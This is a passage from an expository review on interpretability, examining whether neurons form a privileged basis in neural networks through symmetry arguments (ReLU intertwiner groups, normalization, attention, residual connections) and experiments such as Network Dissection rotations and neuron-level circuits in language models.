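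In tests on a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters, most pairs of separable concepts came out nearly perpendicular. The choice of inner product still rests on assumptions, including that every token counts equally. It also determines only lengths and angles. After the space is rescaled so that C is the identity, any rotation preserves them, so the causal inner product doesn't supply a privileged basis.

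### Comparing independently trained networks

Two networks that start from different random weights could end up with related features on unrelated axes. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine Pythia-70m models from separate training runs. The models have the same architecture, with a 512-dimensional residual stream. McCann recorded each model's stream at seven points on the same text, then applied a sparse autoencoder trained on one model to the activations of the others.

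McCann measured success by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean. Averaged over models, it ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across the seven points and was negative from the output of the third layer onward. For each pair of models at each point, McCann then fitted the single rotation R that brought the two sets of activations closest together. After this rotation, the same autoencoder's explained variance was 0.85 to 0.99. The result was similar for a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained five times on a bracket-matching task. Its explained variance was negative before rotation and at least 0.965 afterwards.

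McCann concludes that trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation, and that the rotation is uniformly random. The evidence for this is mixed. Reconstruction is a weak test of whether features match, because in the bracket models the autoencoders also reconstructed Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, explaining 0.94 to 0.98 of its variance. Much of the recovery could therefore come from aligning the directions of greatest variance. A stricter test compares when individual autoencoder features fire. In the Pythia models, the average correlation across models rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards, which is still far from a full match.

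The networks were not rotated copies of each other either. In four pairs of bracket models with the same input and output weights, McCann searched for a combination of rotation, reordering and rescaling that would make the remaining weights match. In every pair, at least one matrix had a mean squared error of 0.26 or more, compared with the target of 0.001 that McCann had set in advance. The models' activations are approximately similar, but premise 1 concerns an exact symmetry.

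McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia model and found that, without any rotation, directions in one dictionary closely matched directions in another, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at most points. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. If the axes of the two models were unrelated, the best match for a direction among 4,096 random ones in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many of their directions barely moved. Repeating the comparison with different starting weights would test this.

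R could also be a reordering of the coordinates rather than a general rotation. Suppose each feature had its own coordinate in both models, but in a different order. The axes would then be privileged in both, and only their numbering would be conventional. An autoencoder would still fail to transfer, and fitting R would still fix this, because a permutation counts as a rotation in the broad sense used here.

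Two of McCann's tests can't distinguish these possibilities. The first is the distance between R and the identity matrix, the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. For a uniformly random rotation it is close to √(2d), which is 32 when d is 512, and McCann's average was 31.99. But a random permutation gives nearly the same distance. It leaves one coordinate in place on average, and each of the other 511 adds 2 to the squared distance, so the distance is about √1,022, or 31.97.

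The second test compares the eigenvalues of R, which lie on a circle, with those of random rotations. The eigenvalues of a permutation also lie on the circle, and each cycle of n coordinates contributes n evenly spaced points. A random permutation of 512 coordinates has about seven cycles, so the cumulative distribution of its eigenvalues would typically differ from an even one by at most about 7/512, or 0.014. McCann's test rejects a match at the usual 5% level only when the difference reaches about 0.06, so a typical random permutation would pass.

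A third measurement does rule out a pure permutation. McCann looked for the permutation closest to R and found an average distance of 29.6, where a true permutation would give zero. He attributes the small reduction from 32 to the search, which would find a permutation slightly closer to any random matrix. That explains most of the reduction but not all of it. In a uniformly random 512-dimensional rotation, the largest entry in each row averages about 0.135, so even the closest permutation should be at least 29.8 away. The difference between 29.6 and 29.8 is small but larger than the spread McCann reports. It could mean that a few coordinates in one model correspond almost exactly to single coordinates in another, while the rest are thoroughly mixed.

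McCann, an independent researcher, did the study alone, and its largest models have 71 million parameters. He leaves open whether the results replicate in models with more than 10 billion parameters.

Oskin also compared models from different training runs. After lining up the read-out directions of two models, he found that their directions for the same concepts in earlier layers were about 90° apart, no closer than unrelated directions would be. He then tested fixed rotations inserted partway through the network before training, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. He calls the choice of directions in the earlier layers a "free gauge", but this freedom differs from van Nierop's, in which a shared rotation turns the concept and read-out directions together and preserves the angles between them. Oskin's two models differ in those angles, so the difference between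 them is real by the standard of premise 2, even if it came from the random starting weights.

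## Which network operations respect rotations

The whole residual stream can be rotated without changing what the network computes only if every operation that acts on the stream can compensate for the rotation. Paul Smolensky examined the underlying issue in "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", a chapter in the 1986 collection on early neural networks *Parallel Distributed Processing*. He compared describing a network's state by the activity of each unit (neuron) with describing it by the strengths of patterns spread over many units, where each pattern stands for a concept. The two descriptions are equivalent in a linear network, but nonlinearity breaks the equivalence.

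Suppose a network updates its state x to Wx, and let the columns of an invertible matrix P be the patterns, so that x = Pc, where c lists their strengths. The update then changes c to (P⁻¹WP)c, which is also a matrix times a vector, so no one could tell from this rule alone whether the axes were units or patterns. If each unit also applies a function σ, the strengths change to P⁻¹σ(WPc) instead. The function σ acts on each coordinate separately in the unit description, but it generally mixes coordinates in the pattern description.

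*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) credits Smolensky with proposing that a basis at an angle to the neuron axes can reveal interpretable structure, as the rotated axes did in the French and dog example.

### Functions that act on each coordinate

The result of applying ReLU to a vector depends on the axes along which ReLU acts. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) counterclockwise by 45°, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged because it has no negative entries, and rotating back gives (1, −1). If we first rotate clockwise by 45° instead, we get (0, −√2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and rotating back still gives (0, 0).

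Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of basis such functions do allow. They define the intertwiner group of a function σ as the set of invertible matrices A for which there is another invertible matrix B with

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x

Applying A before the function σ has the same effect as applying B after it. So if we replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂B⁻¹, the two layers together still compute W₂σ(W₁x).

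A and B need not be equal. If σ squares each coordinate and A is diag(2, 3), the result is (4x₁², 9x₂²), so B is diag(4, 9). These are the groups that Godfrey and colleagues give for some common functions:

| Function applied to each coordinate | Changes allowed before it (A) | Matching change after it (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (no nonlinearity) | Any invertible matrix | The same matrix |
| Sigmoid, eˣ/(1 + eˣ) | Reorderings | The same reordering |
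| ReLU | Reorderings with positive rescaling of each coordinate | The same matrix |
| Gaussian bump, proportional to exp(−x²/2) | Reorderings with sign flips | The reordering without the sign flips |
| Power xᵈ, with d at least 2 | Reorderings with nonzero rescaling of each coordinate | The same reordering, with each factor raised to the power d |

Only the identity allows a rotation by 45°. For the other functions, the only rotations in the group are reorderings, in some cases with sign flips. Current language models mostly use GELU and SiLU, smoother relatives of ReLU that allow reorderings but no rescaling. The standard form of SwiGLU multiplies the SiLU of one linear projection of the residual stream by a second linear projection. We can rescale the second projection and undo the change in the output matrix, but we still can't mix two neurons.

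Theorem 3.3 in the same paper shows that an invertible matrix belongs to ReLU's group exactly when it maps the set of rays from the origin along the positive neuron axes to itself. Such a matrix can only reorder the axes and rescale them by positive factors.

Conversely, we can recover the axes from the group. If every matrix in ReLU's group preserves some finite set of rays, then each ray in the set runs along a neuron axis, in the positive or negative direction. For example, rescaling the first coordinate can move the ray through (1, 1) to the ray through (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 1) and so on, so no finite set containing it can be preserved. The same rescaling leaves the ray through (1, 0) in place. In two or more dimensions, a linear layer's group contains every rotation and preserves no finite set of rays, so we can't recover any axes from it.

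This half of the theorem doesn't carry over to sigmoid, GELU or SiLU. Their symmetry groups contain only reorderings of the coordinates, and with two neurons, swapping the coordinates preserves both the pair of rays along the axes and the pair through (2, 1) and (1, 2). The neuron axes are still special for these functions, but we have to look beyond the group to the function itself to see why. From any starting point, a small change to one input coordinate changes only the matching output coordinate, while a small change along (2, 1) moves the output along (2, 1) only where the function has the same slope in both coordinates.

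Godfrey and colleagues tested the algebra on a five-layer image classifier with no residual connections. After training it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they transformed the weights of one layer just before its ReLU, using either a random element of ReLU's group or a random rotation. They then froze the network up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the data). The transformations from ReLU's group reduced accuracy much less than the rotations did. The later layers could in principle undo a transformation from ReLU's group exactly, but no change to the next weight matrix can undo a random rotation for every possible input.

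The group also accounts for part of the difference between separately trained networks. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one CIFAR-10 classifier to the late layers of another through a connecting matrix. When they restricted this matrix to ReLU's group, the combined network lost less than about 10% accuracy at most layers. An unrestricted matrix did noticeably better, so one network's neurons are not just reordered and rescaled copies of the other's.

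They suggest only that the theorem might justify studying individual neurons, since whether trained neurons are in fact meaningful is an experimental matter.

### Symmetries beyond a change of basis

A ReLU layer also has symmetries outside the intertwiner group. The simplest replaces a neuron with two copies, each with the original's output weights halved. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues such symmetries for networks with one hidden layer. Besides duplicate neurons, the catalogue includes groups of neurons whose outputs cancel and groups whose contributions combine into a linear function.

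Linear combinations of neuron outputs matter because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Suppose three neurons receive values that always add up to zero, and the next layer adds their outputs. Flipping the signs of all their incoming weights then leaves the total unchanged. For an input that originally gives the neurons (3, −1, −2), the flip changes their outputs from (3, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 2). For one that gives them (3, −2, −1), it changes the outputs from (3, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 1). The total is 3 every time. These two inputs gave the same hidden vector before the flip but give different ones after it, so no change of basis could take the old hidden vectors to the new ones.

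So a network's function determines less about its hidden layer than the intertwiner group suggests. Rotations preserve the inner products between hidden vectors, but these changes don't. Theiss and colleagues found that networks computing exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated tables of inner products. The table becomes unique under certain conditions, such as choosing the weights with the smallest norm.

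None of this restores the freedom to rotate. Theiss and colleagues prove that all the symmetries in their catalogue act on the hidden layer by adding, duplicating or scaling the outputs of individual neurons, or by reversing those steps. For ReLU, the reason is that the layer's function has a crease wherever a neuron switches on or off, unless the contributions of several neurons cancel there. Any ReLU layer that computes the same function needs a neuron that switches at each crease.

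### Attention heads

An attention head applies no function separately to each coordinate of its internal vectors. Two projections, the queries and keys, determine its attention weights. As described in the previous section, multiplying a head's queries by any invertible matrix leaves these weights unchanged if its keys are multiplied by the inverse transpose.

The head has a second free matrix for the vectors it averages, called values. Multiplying every value vⱼ by an invertible matrix H also multiplies the weighted average a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … by H, and including H⁻¹ in the output matrix undoes this. The smallest GPT-2 model has 144 heads with 64 dimensions each. Two free 64 × 64 matrices per head give 144 × 2 × 4,096 = 1,179,648 free parameters, the number van Nierop reports.

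Attention is nonlinear because of the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to get weights. The exponential acts on each score separately, but there is one score per token, so the softmax's axes are tokens rather than directions in the head or the residual stream.

The softmax at the end of the model has a different kind of symmetry. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* points out that adding the same vector to every row of the matrix before a softmax doesn't change its output, because all the scores shift by the same amount. The token vectors therefore have no fixed origin, and the angles between them depend on which origin we choose.

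Rotary position embeddings, which many recent models use, remove most of the freedom to change the basis of queries and keys. They group the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The attention scores then depend on how far apart two tokens are. To keep the scores the same at every distance, a change of basis has to give the same result whether it comes before or after these rotations. Only rotating and scaling within each pair meets this condition. A head with 64 dimensions has 32 pairs, so the change of basis has 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. Such a head has privileged planes but no privileged axes within them. The model doesn't rotate the values, so their basis can still be changed as freely as before.

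### Residual connections

Each attention head can have its own change of basis, but van Nierop found that skip connections require the whole residual stream to share one. Godfrey and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their matrices A. Even with this restriction, their result about hidden vectors holds only at the ends of residual blocks, and they found no equivalent for the layers inside the blocks.

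*Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026) explains where this restriction comes from. In the networks it studies, each layer replaces its input h with h + σ(Wh). Suppose we apply a matrix M₀ to the stream before a layer and a different matrix M₁ after it. The skip connection carries M₀h forward, but the new coordinates require M₁h, so the layer would have to add the missing (M₁ − M₀)h to its usual output.

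If σ is the identity, M₀ and M₁ can differ, because some choice of W can always compensate. In a linear network with 16 layers and 256 dimensions, that leaves 15 × 256² = 983,040 free parameters even with skip connections. A nonlinear layer can't generally produce the missing linear term, so M₀ and M₁ have to be equal. Both a skip connection and a nonlinearity are therefore needed to make the layers share one set of axes.

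In these small networks, σ's output goes directly into the stream. If σ is ReLU, the shared change of basis must therefore be in ReLU's group of reorderings and rescalings, which rules out most rotations. A transformer also needs one shared change of basis, but it can be any rotation of the stream, because the matrices on both sides of the MLP neurons can absorb it.

Jeong and colleagues also measured how this affects trained weights. They found the input direction that each layer's weight matrix amplifies most, then computed the absolute cosine between the directions for consecutive layers. In networks trained to classify handwritten digits, the average was 0.96 with ReLU and skip connections, 0.36 with ReLU alone and 0.26 with skip connections alone. With skip connections and a nonlinear function that respects rotations, it was 0.44. They conclude that the alignment depends on breaking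 rotational symmetry, and that nonlinearity is not enough.

Their other measurements complicate this conclusion. They made the same comparison for the gradients added up over training, which show how the data pushed each layer. Without an activation function, average alignment was 0.85 for the gradients but only 0.26 for the weights, so most of it was lost as the layers' axes drifted apart. With the rotation-respecting function, it was 0.48 for the gradients and 0.44 for the weights, so little was lost to drift, as one would expect if any nonlinear layer keeps the axes from drifting apart. The weights were less aligned than with ReLU mainly because the gradients were also less aligned.

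An optimizer can treat the layers together because they share one set of axes. Gong and colleagues derive their ARO optimizer from the rotational symmetry of the residual stream, and report that sharing its rotations across layers and modules improves performance.

### Normalization

If a transformer had no normalization, the matrices that write to and read from its residual stream could absorb any invertible map applied throughout the stream, just as they absorb a rotation. Normalization rules out most of these maps.

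RMSNorm, which the gpt-oss models use, divides a vector by its root mean square. If we stretch the space by diag(2, 1) before normalizing, no reading matrix applied afterwards can recover all the original results. Without the stretch, RMSNorm turns (1, 0) into (1.41, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 1.41), and leaves (1, 1) unchanged. With the stretch, the first two vectors become (2, 0) and (0, 1), which still normalize to (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), so the reading matrix must be the identity. But the third vector becomes (2, 1), which normalizes to (1.26, 0.63), and the identity doesn't turn that back into (1, 1).

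More generally, RMSNorm produces √d x/|x|, where |x| is the length of x. After a change M, it produces √d Mx/|Mx|. If the reading matrix undoes M, the result is √d x/|Mx|. This matches the original for every x only if M preserves all lengths, or multiplies them all by the same constant, which the reading matrix can cancel. RMSNorm therefore narrows the allowed changes to the stream from all invertible maps to rotations, optionally combined with one overall change of scale.

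RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain, and this scaling depends on the axes when the gains are unequal. In most current models, the matrix that comes next can absorb the gains. For example, gains of (2, 1) followed by a row of weights (1, 2) have the same effect as gains of (1, 1) followed by (2, 2). Once we fold the gains into the matrices that follow, RMSNorm respects every rotation.

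This trick works only if a matrix directly follows the gains. The original 2017 transformer and the language model BERT normalize the stream itself after each addition, so the next skip connection carries the multiplied coordinates forward with no matrix to absorb the gains. Models that normalize a block's output just before adding it to the stream have the same problem. In these designs, unequal gains give the stream's coordinates architectural privilege.

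LayerNorm, which the GPT-2 models use, subtracts the mean of the entries before it rescales them. It turns (3, 4) into (−0.5, 0.5) and then into (−1, 1). The matrix R from the earlier examples turns (3, 4) into (5, 0), which LayerNorm turns into (1, −1). If we apply R after LayerNorm instead, we get (0.2, 1.4), so the order matters.

Subtracting the mean removes the part of the vector that lies along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1), which is why van Nierop's shared rotation has to leave that direction unchanged. Gains aside, the architecture thus privileges one direction, and leaves the remaining d − 1 dimensions free to rotate. The all-ones direction makes the same angle with every coordinate axis, so it gives no reason for any particular coordinate to stand out. (Elhage and colleagues nevertheless trained a model with LayerNorm replaced, to check whether it was behind the extreme coordinates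 they had found.)

Even this one direction matters little in models that normalize the stream each time they read from it. LayerNorm removes the part of the stream along this direction before any block receives it, so we can subtract the mean from every vector the model writes without affecting the output. LayerNorm then has no mean left to subtract and does the same as RMSNorm. If we replace it with RMSNorm, the model is again symmetric under all rotations of the stream.

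Batch normalization, which is common in image classifiers, is much more restrictive. It standardizes each coordinate separately, using that coordinate's mean and variance over a batch of inputs. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* lists batch normalization's symmetry as positive rescaling of each coordinate, which dividing by the standard deviation cancels out.

### Activation functions without special axes

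RMSNorm without gains is a nonlinear function that respects rotations, because it multiplies each vector by a number that depends only on the vector's length. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, uses the same idea for activation functions. He calls an activation function isotropic if it is equivariant under every rotation. His main example is an isotropic version of tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1:

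f(x) = tanh(|x|) x/|x|

The isotropic tanh maps (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, to 0.76 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (0.46, 0.61). Applying tanh to each coordinate gives (0.54, 0.66) instead. On rotated axes, where the same vector is (1, 0), both functions give (0.76, 0). Rotating that back to the original axes gives (0.46, 0.61), so only the isotropic version gives the same result on both sets of axes. The two functions are identical for vectors along a coordinate axis and differ for all others.

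Networks can learn with nonlinearities that respect rotations. In experiments on handwritten digits by Jeong and colleagues, a network with such a nonlinearity reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.6% for ReLU and 90.9% for no activation function. Applying a function to each coordinate separately is therefore a design choice, at least for small networks on easy tasks.

But an isotropic function f can only change a vector's length or reverse its direction, because any reflection that leaves a vector x fixed must also leave f(x) fixed, so f(x) must lie on the same line as x. ReLU, however, can set one coordinate to zero and keep another. With the three features 120° apart, ReLU turned the readings (1, −½, −½) into (1, 0, 0), which recovered the one feature that was present. An isotropic function would scale all three readings by the same factor, so the interference would remain.

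Changing the activation function doesn't remove every source of special axes. Bird lists normalizers, initial weights, weight penalties and optimizers among the other sources. He trained autoencoders, which reconstruct their input, partly because a classifier's output layer has one axis for each class and could reintroduce special directions.

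## Whether neurons are more meaningful than other directions

ReLU gives a layer special axes, but training could still place the layer's features at an angle to them. Researchers have tested this by comparing neurons with other directions in trained networks, and the earliest comparisons gave conflicting results.

### Neurons and random directions

Before 2013, researchers often interpreted a neuron by looking at the images that activated it most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tried the same method on random directions. For each direction, they looked for the held-out images whose activation vectors had the largest inner product with it. They did this for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for AlexNet, which classifies photographs.

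The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. In the MNIST network, for example, the top images for one neuron shared round strokes at the bottom of the digit, and those for one random direction shared loops at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and that the neuron basis is no better than a random one for inspecting that space.

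Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and looked only at those farthest along each direction. Some of their rows of MNIST images, for neurons and random directions alike, are almost all 2s. This would be expected if the layer clusters images by digit, because the images farthest along almost any direction would then come from one or two clusters. The method could therefore make most directions look meaningful. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that the method doesn't explain how the network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

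In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the visual comparison with a measurement. They studied convolutional networks, in which each unit applies the same weights at many positions in an image, producing a map of where it responds. They compared these maps with the regions people had labelled in Broden, a collection of images covering 1,197 concepts, including objects, materials and colors.

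For each unit, they set a threshold that its response exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations. They then scored how well the regions above the threshold match the regions with a given label by dividing the area of their overlap by the total area they cover. If a unit responds strongly on 100 pixels, the label covers 200 and they share 60, the score is 60/240 = 0.25. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. This standard is lenient, since two regions of equal size meet it if they share about 8% of their pixels. A layer's overall score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

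Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the resulting labels described what activated each unit. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human-written ones. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden had too few labels for simple colors and textures.

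Randomly rotating the 256 units of the last convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes reduced the number of concepts the units detected by 80%. Among partial rotations, larger ones reduced the number more. The next layer could undo the rotation exactly, so a network can compute the same function with interpretable or uninterpretable units. A longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant fall in the number of concepts detected after rotation in two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on objects.

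Activation along a random direction in a 256-neuron layer is a weighted sum of all the neurons' activations, with weights typically about 1/16 in magnitude. If different neurons respond to different concepts, this sum responds weakly to many concepts, and few image regions activate it strongly because of any one of them.

This is good evidence that AlexNet's neurons match familiar concepts better than random directions do, but not that they match them better than all other directions. Suppose a concept's true direction were 30° from a neuron's axis. Its cosine with the neuron's axis would be 0.87, while its cosine with a random direction would typically be about 0.06. The neuron would match the concept much better than a random direction would, even though a better direction exists. Sparse autoencoders are used to find such directions, so their success is compatible with the fall that Bau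 and colleagues found.

### Removing the activation function

If the neurons' advantage comes from ReLU, it should disappear in a layer without ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues derived this expectation from their theorem about ReLU's symmetries and tested it by repeating the rotation experiment on three image classifiers. The first was an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to the sum after each skip connection. The second was a ResNet-50 they trained without that ReLU, and the third was a ConvNeXt, a newer design with no activation function at that point.

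As the rotation increased, the number of interpretable units fell in the ordinary ResNet-50, stayed about the same in the modified version, and rose in the ConvNeXt. The modified ResNet-50 is the cleaner comparison because a ConvNeXt differs from a ResNet in many other ways.

The networks without ReLU had far fewer interpretable units on any axes. Removing ReLU therefore seems to have taken away much of the neurons' advantage; it did not make all directions as interpretable as neurons had been.

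The rise in the ConvNeXt is harder to explain. It may be related to the metric, since Godfrey and colleagues reported the share of units that match any concept, whereas Bau and colleagues counted distinct concepts. If a few directions with large values carry most of the recognizable content, a rotation spreads that content over many units. More units could then pass the lenient threshold, even if many of them detected the same concept.

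### Do the labels favor neurons?

Scores like these depend partly on the labels the analyst chooses, because the test measures how well directions match concepts that people have named. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden, even one that people would recognize. A rotated unit might respond consistently to something nobody has a word for. One could even write labels to suit the rotated units, each label an odd mixture of the original concepts, and the neurons would then score worse.

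The choice of labels still doesn't explain why the neurons match them. People annotated the images without reference to AlexNet, and nothing about a concept such as "lamp" favors one set of axes in a 256-dimensional space over another. The modified ResNet-50 helps check whether the labelling method is biased toward coordinate axes. If it were, the original units should have had an advantage with or without ReLU.

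The scoring rule introduces a different bias, because it uses only the upper end of each unit's range. Reversing the sign of every unit in a ReLU layer leaves the axes the same, but each unit is then highest where it previously gave no response, so almost none of them still count as detectors. A rotated unit can similarly have a recognizable concept at its lower end, which the score does not measure.

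This bias could explain only part of the 80% fall. Reversing all the signs of a uniformly random rotation of 256 dimensions gives another uniformly random rotation, so on average the lower ends would detect as many concepts as the upper ends. Counting both ends could at most double the rotated total, from 20% to 40% of the neurons' total.

### Rotating a layer and retraining

Retraining experiments avoid the problem of labels. In the experiment described in the previous section, Godfrey and colleagues found that later layers recovered better from ReLU's own symmetries than from random rotations, and this held over ten trials.

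In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) extended the test to successive layers. They took the same kind of small image classifier, trained to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and applied a random rotation to the first layer just before its ReLU. They froze that layer and retrained the others on the same images. Then they rotated and froze the second layer, retrained the rest, and continued this way through the network.

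Retraining could not make up for the rotations. The error grew as the rotations went deeper, and it was about as large as it would have been if the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Rotating and freezing a single layer also increased the error, especially for later layers. Much of the benefit of training a layer therefore seems to depend on how its weights line up with the axes on which ReLU acts.

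These rotations come before ReLU, so they change which information ReLU discards. In *Network Dissection*, the rotation came after the layer's computation, and the next layer could reverse it. The retraining tests thus show that the network's performance depends on which combinations of inputs its neurons cut off at zero. They don't measure whether a person could understand those combinations.

### Many good bases

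Brown and colleagues tested whether every training run puts the same features on the axes, as one might expect if the axes matter this much. They trained pairs of networks from different random weights, reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, and averaged the correlation between matched neurons. A score of 1 would mean that the two networks had the same neurons in a different order.

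In ResNet classifiers up to 32 times the standard width, the score was well below 1 and barely changed with width. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched each other less well than two untrained ones.

Brown and colleagues concluded that successfully averaging the weights of two wide networks is weak evidence that their neurons match, because wide networks tolerate noise well. Earlier research had found that if one reorders the neurons of two wide networks and then averages their weights, the result can be almost as accurate as the originals, which seemed to show that the neurons matched. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also worked better in wider networks when they skipped the reordering, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one.

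A random rotation can ruin a layer even though separate training runs find different neurons, because good bases can be numerous but still rare among all possible bases. For example, two networks could both have neurons that detect curves, as in InceptionV1, with one network's detectors at 0°, 30°, 60° and so on, and the other's at 15°, 45°, 75° and so on. Both sets cover every orientation about equally well. Each detector in one network overlaps with two in the other but matches neither, so reordering the neurons can't make the sets match. A random rotation of either set would mix all the orientations before the ReLU, and the next layer would no longer receive clear signals about any of them.

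The choice of basis can also carry over from one layer to the next. Brown and colleagues trained a network, copied its early layers into a second network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from new random weights. Freezing two blocks was enough to make the later neurons in the two networks match much better, both in ConvNeXts and in vision transformers. In the ConvNeXts, freezing them also reduced the error when the early layers of one network were attached to the late layers of another.

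In 2024, Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues compared the tuning of neural responses across brains and across convolutional networks. In both vision and hearing, they found that brains and networks consistently favored certain axes, and that the networks' axes aligned with those in sensory areas of the cortex. This is consistent with the results of Brown and colleagues, because axes can agree more than chance would predict without the neurons matching one for one.

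### Clusters with and without special axes

Bird tested whether the activation function causes activation vectors to gather around the axes. He trained pairs of small autoencoders that were identical except that one used ordinary tanh and the other used the isotropic tanh described earlier, which treats every direction alike. Each network compressed each CIFAR image into 18 numbers and reconstructed it. He trained five networks of each kind for up to 125 epochs.

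He examined the layer of 18 numbers before any activation function had acted on it. If its vectors clustered around the axes, this couldn't simply be because tanh had squeezed them. The later layers would have to have influenced the earlier weights during training.

Bird looked for clusters in 18 dimensions by taking the plane through each pair of axes, 153 planes in all. In each plane he kept the vectors whose projection has more than 75% of their full length, which are those within about 41° of the plane. He then overlaid the planes in a single density plot.

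With ordinary tanh, the vectors gathered into narrow beams during training, some along the axes and others along the diagonals between two axes. With isotropic tanh, the vectors spread more smoothly and didn't consistently line up with the axes. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, differed from its isotropic version in a similar way.

A vector on a diagonal beam gives two neurons values of equal size, so a cluster there does not correspond to a single neuron. In one of the five ordinary tanh networks, all the beams were diagonal. An activation function can therefore influence where clusters form without putting each one on a neuron's axis.

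In a typical ordinary tanh network, about 200,000 points passed the 75% test by the end of training, compared with about 2,000 early in training and in the isotropic networks. Bird takes this as a sign that the great majority of vectors had moved into the beams. But a vector along one axis passes the test in all 17 planes that contain that axis, so about 12,000 such vectors, from a minority of the training images, could produce the whole count.

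Bird judged the clusters from the plots, without a statistical test. The method can produce faint patterns along the axes even from round Gaussian data, because vectors near an axis appear in many planes. He demonstrated this with simulated samples and argued that the effect is much too weak to explain the beams. In deeper networks, the isotropic versions also had some clusters, usually away from the axes, which he attributed to the task.

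These networks are small, and Bird expects several sources of special axes to interact in larger ones. The plots show only where the activation vectors gather. One would have to inspect the images in each cluster to find out whether the cluster corresponds to a feature.

### Neurons in language models

Neurons in language models are often polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether this makes neurons a poor basis for studying how a model carries out a task. They compared the sizes of circuits (small sets of units that account for a particular behavior) made from neurons, SAE features and other coordinates.

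Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, a model should prefer "have" to "has". They estimated how much each unit contributes to this preference, kept the units with the largest contributions (the circuit) and set all the others to their average values. Faithfulness is the share of the preference that remains. If the difference between the two verbs' scores is 4 in the full model, 0 with every unit set to its average and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also checked that setting only the circuit's units to their averages removes the preference.

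In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of about 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons in total, and in these circuits a neuron counts once for each token at which it matters. Circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP block's output, after the matrix that writes to the residual stream, were about 100 times as large. Two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

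Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons do better because the architecture privileges their axes but not those of the block's output. The comparison is only indirect evidence for this, because the output has 4,096 coordinates instead of 14,336, and the matrix that produces it combines neurons in ways that a rotation does not. Rotating the neurons' values within each layer and measuring the circuits again would be closer to the AlexNet experiment.

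The comparison with SAEs depends on how the researchers chose the units. They first used integrated gradients, which estimates a unit's contribution by averaging its effect over a series of small changes, and SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, which estimates contributions from one backward pass through a simplified, more nearly linear version of the model. In both cases they measured faithfulness in the original model, so the simplification affected only which units they selected.

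Measuring faithfulness doesn't require describing the neurons, so the objection about labels doesn't apply to circuit size. But a small circuit may still be hard to understand. One neuron that Arora and colleagues examined takes negative values on plural subjects in English and seems to take positive values on plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

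Some neurons have clear roles. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, researchers found a circuit of 257 neurons for this question. They selected 23 whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, strengthening, weakening or reversing the neurons changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capital of another state.

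They then varied one "say a capital" neuron between zero and twice its normal value on 50 similar questions. In most cases, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state. A single neuron can therefore have a large and understandable effect. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions, so the example is weak evidence about how interpretable the other 234 are.

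These results are compatible with Bricken and colleagues' finding that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. A model could perform a task with a few neurons even if each of them also takes part in unrelated tasks. Circuits made of neurons would then be compact, although other directions would be easier to describe clearly.

### Training with sparse weights

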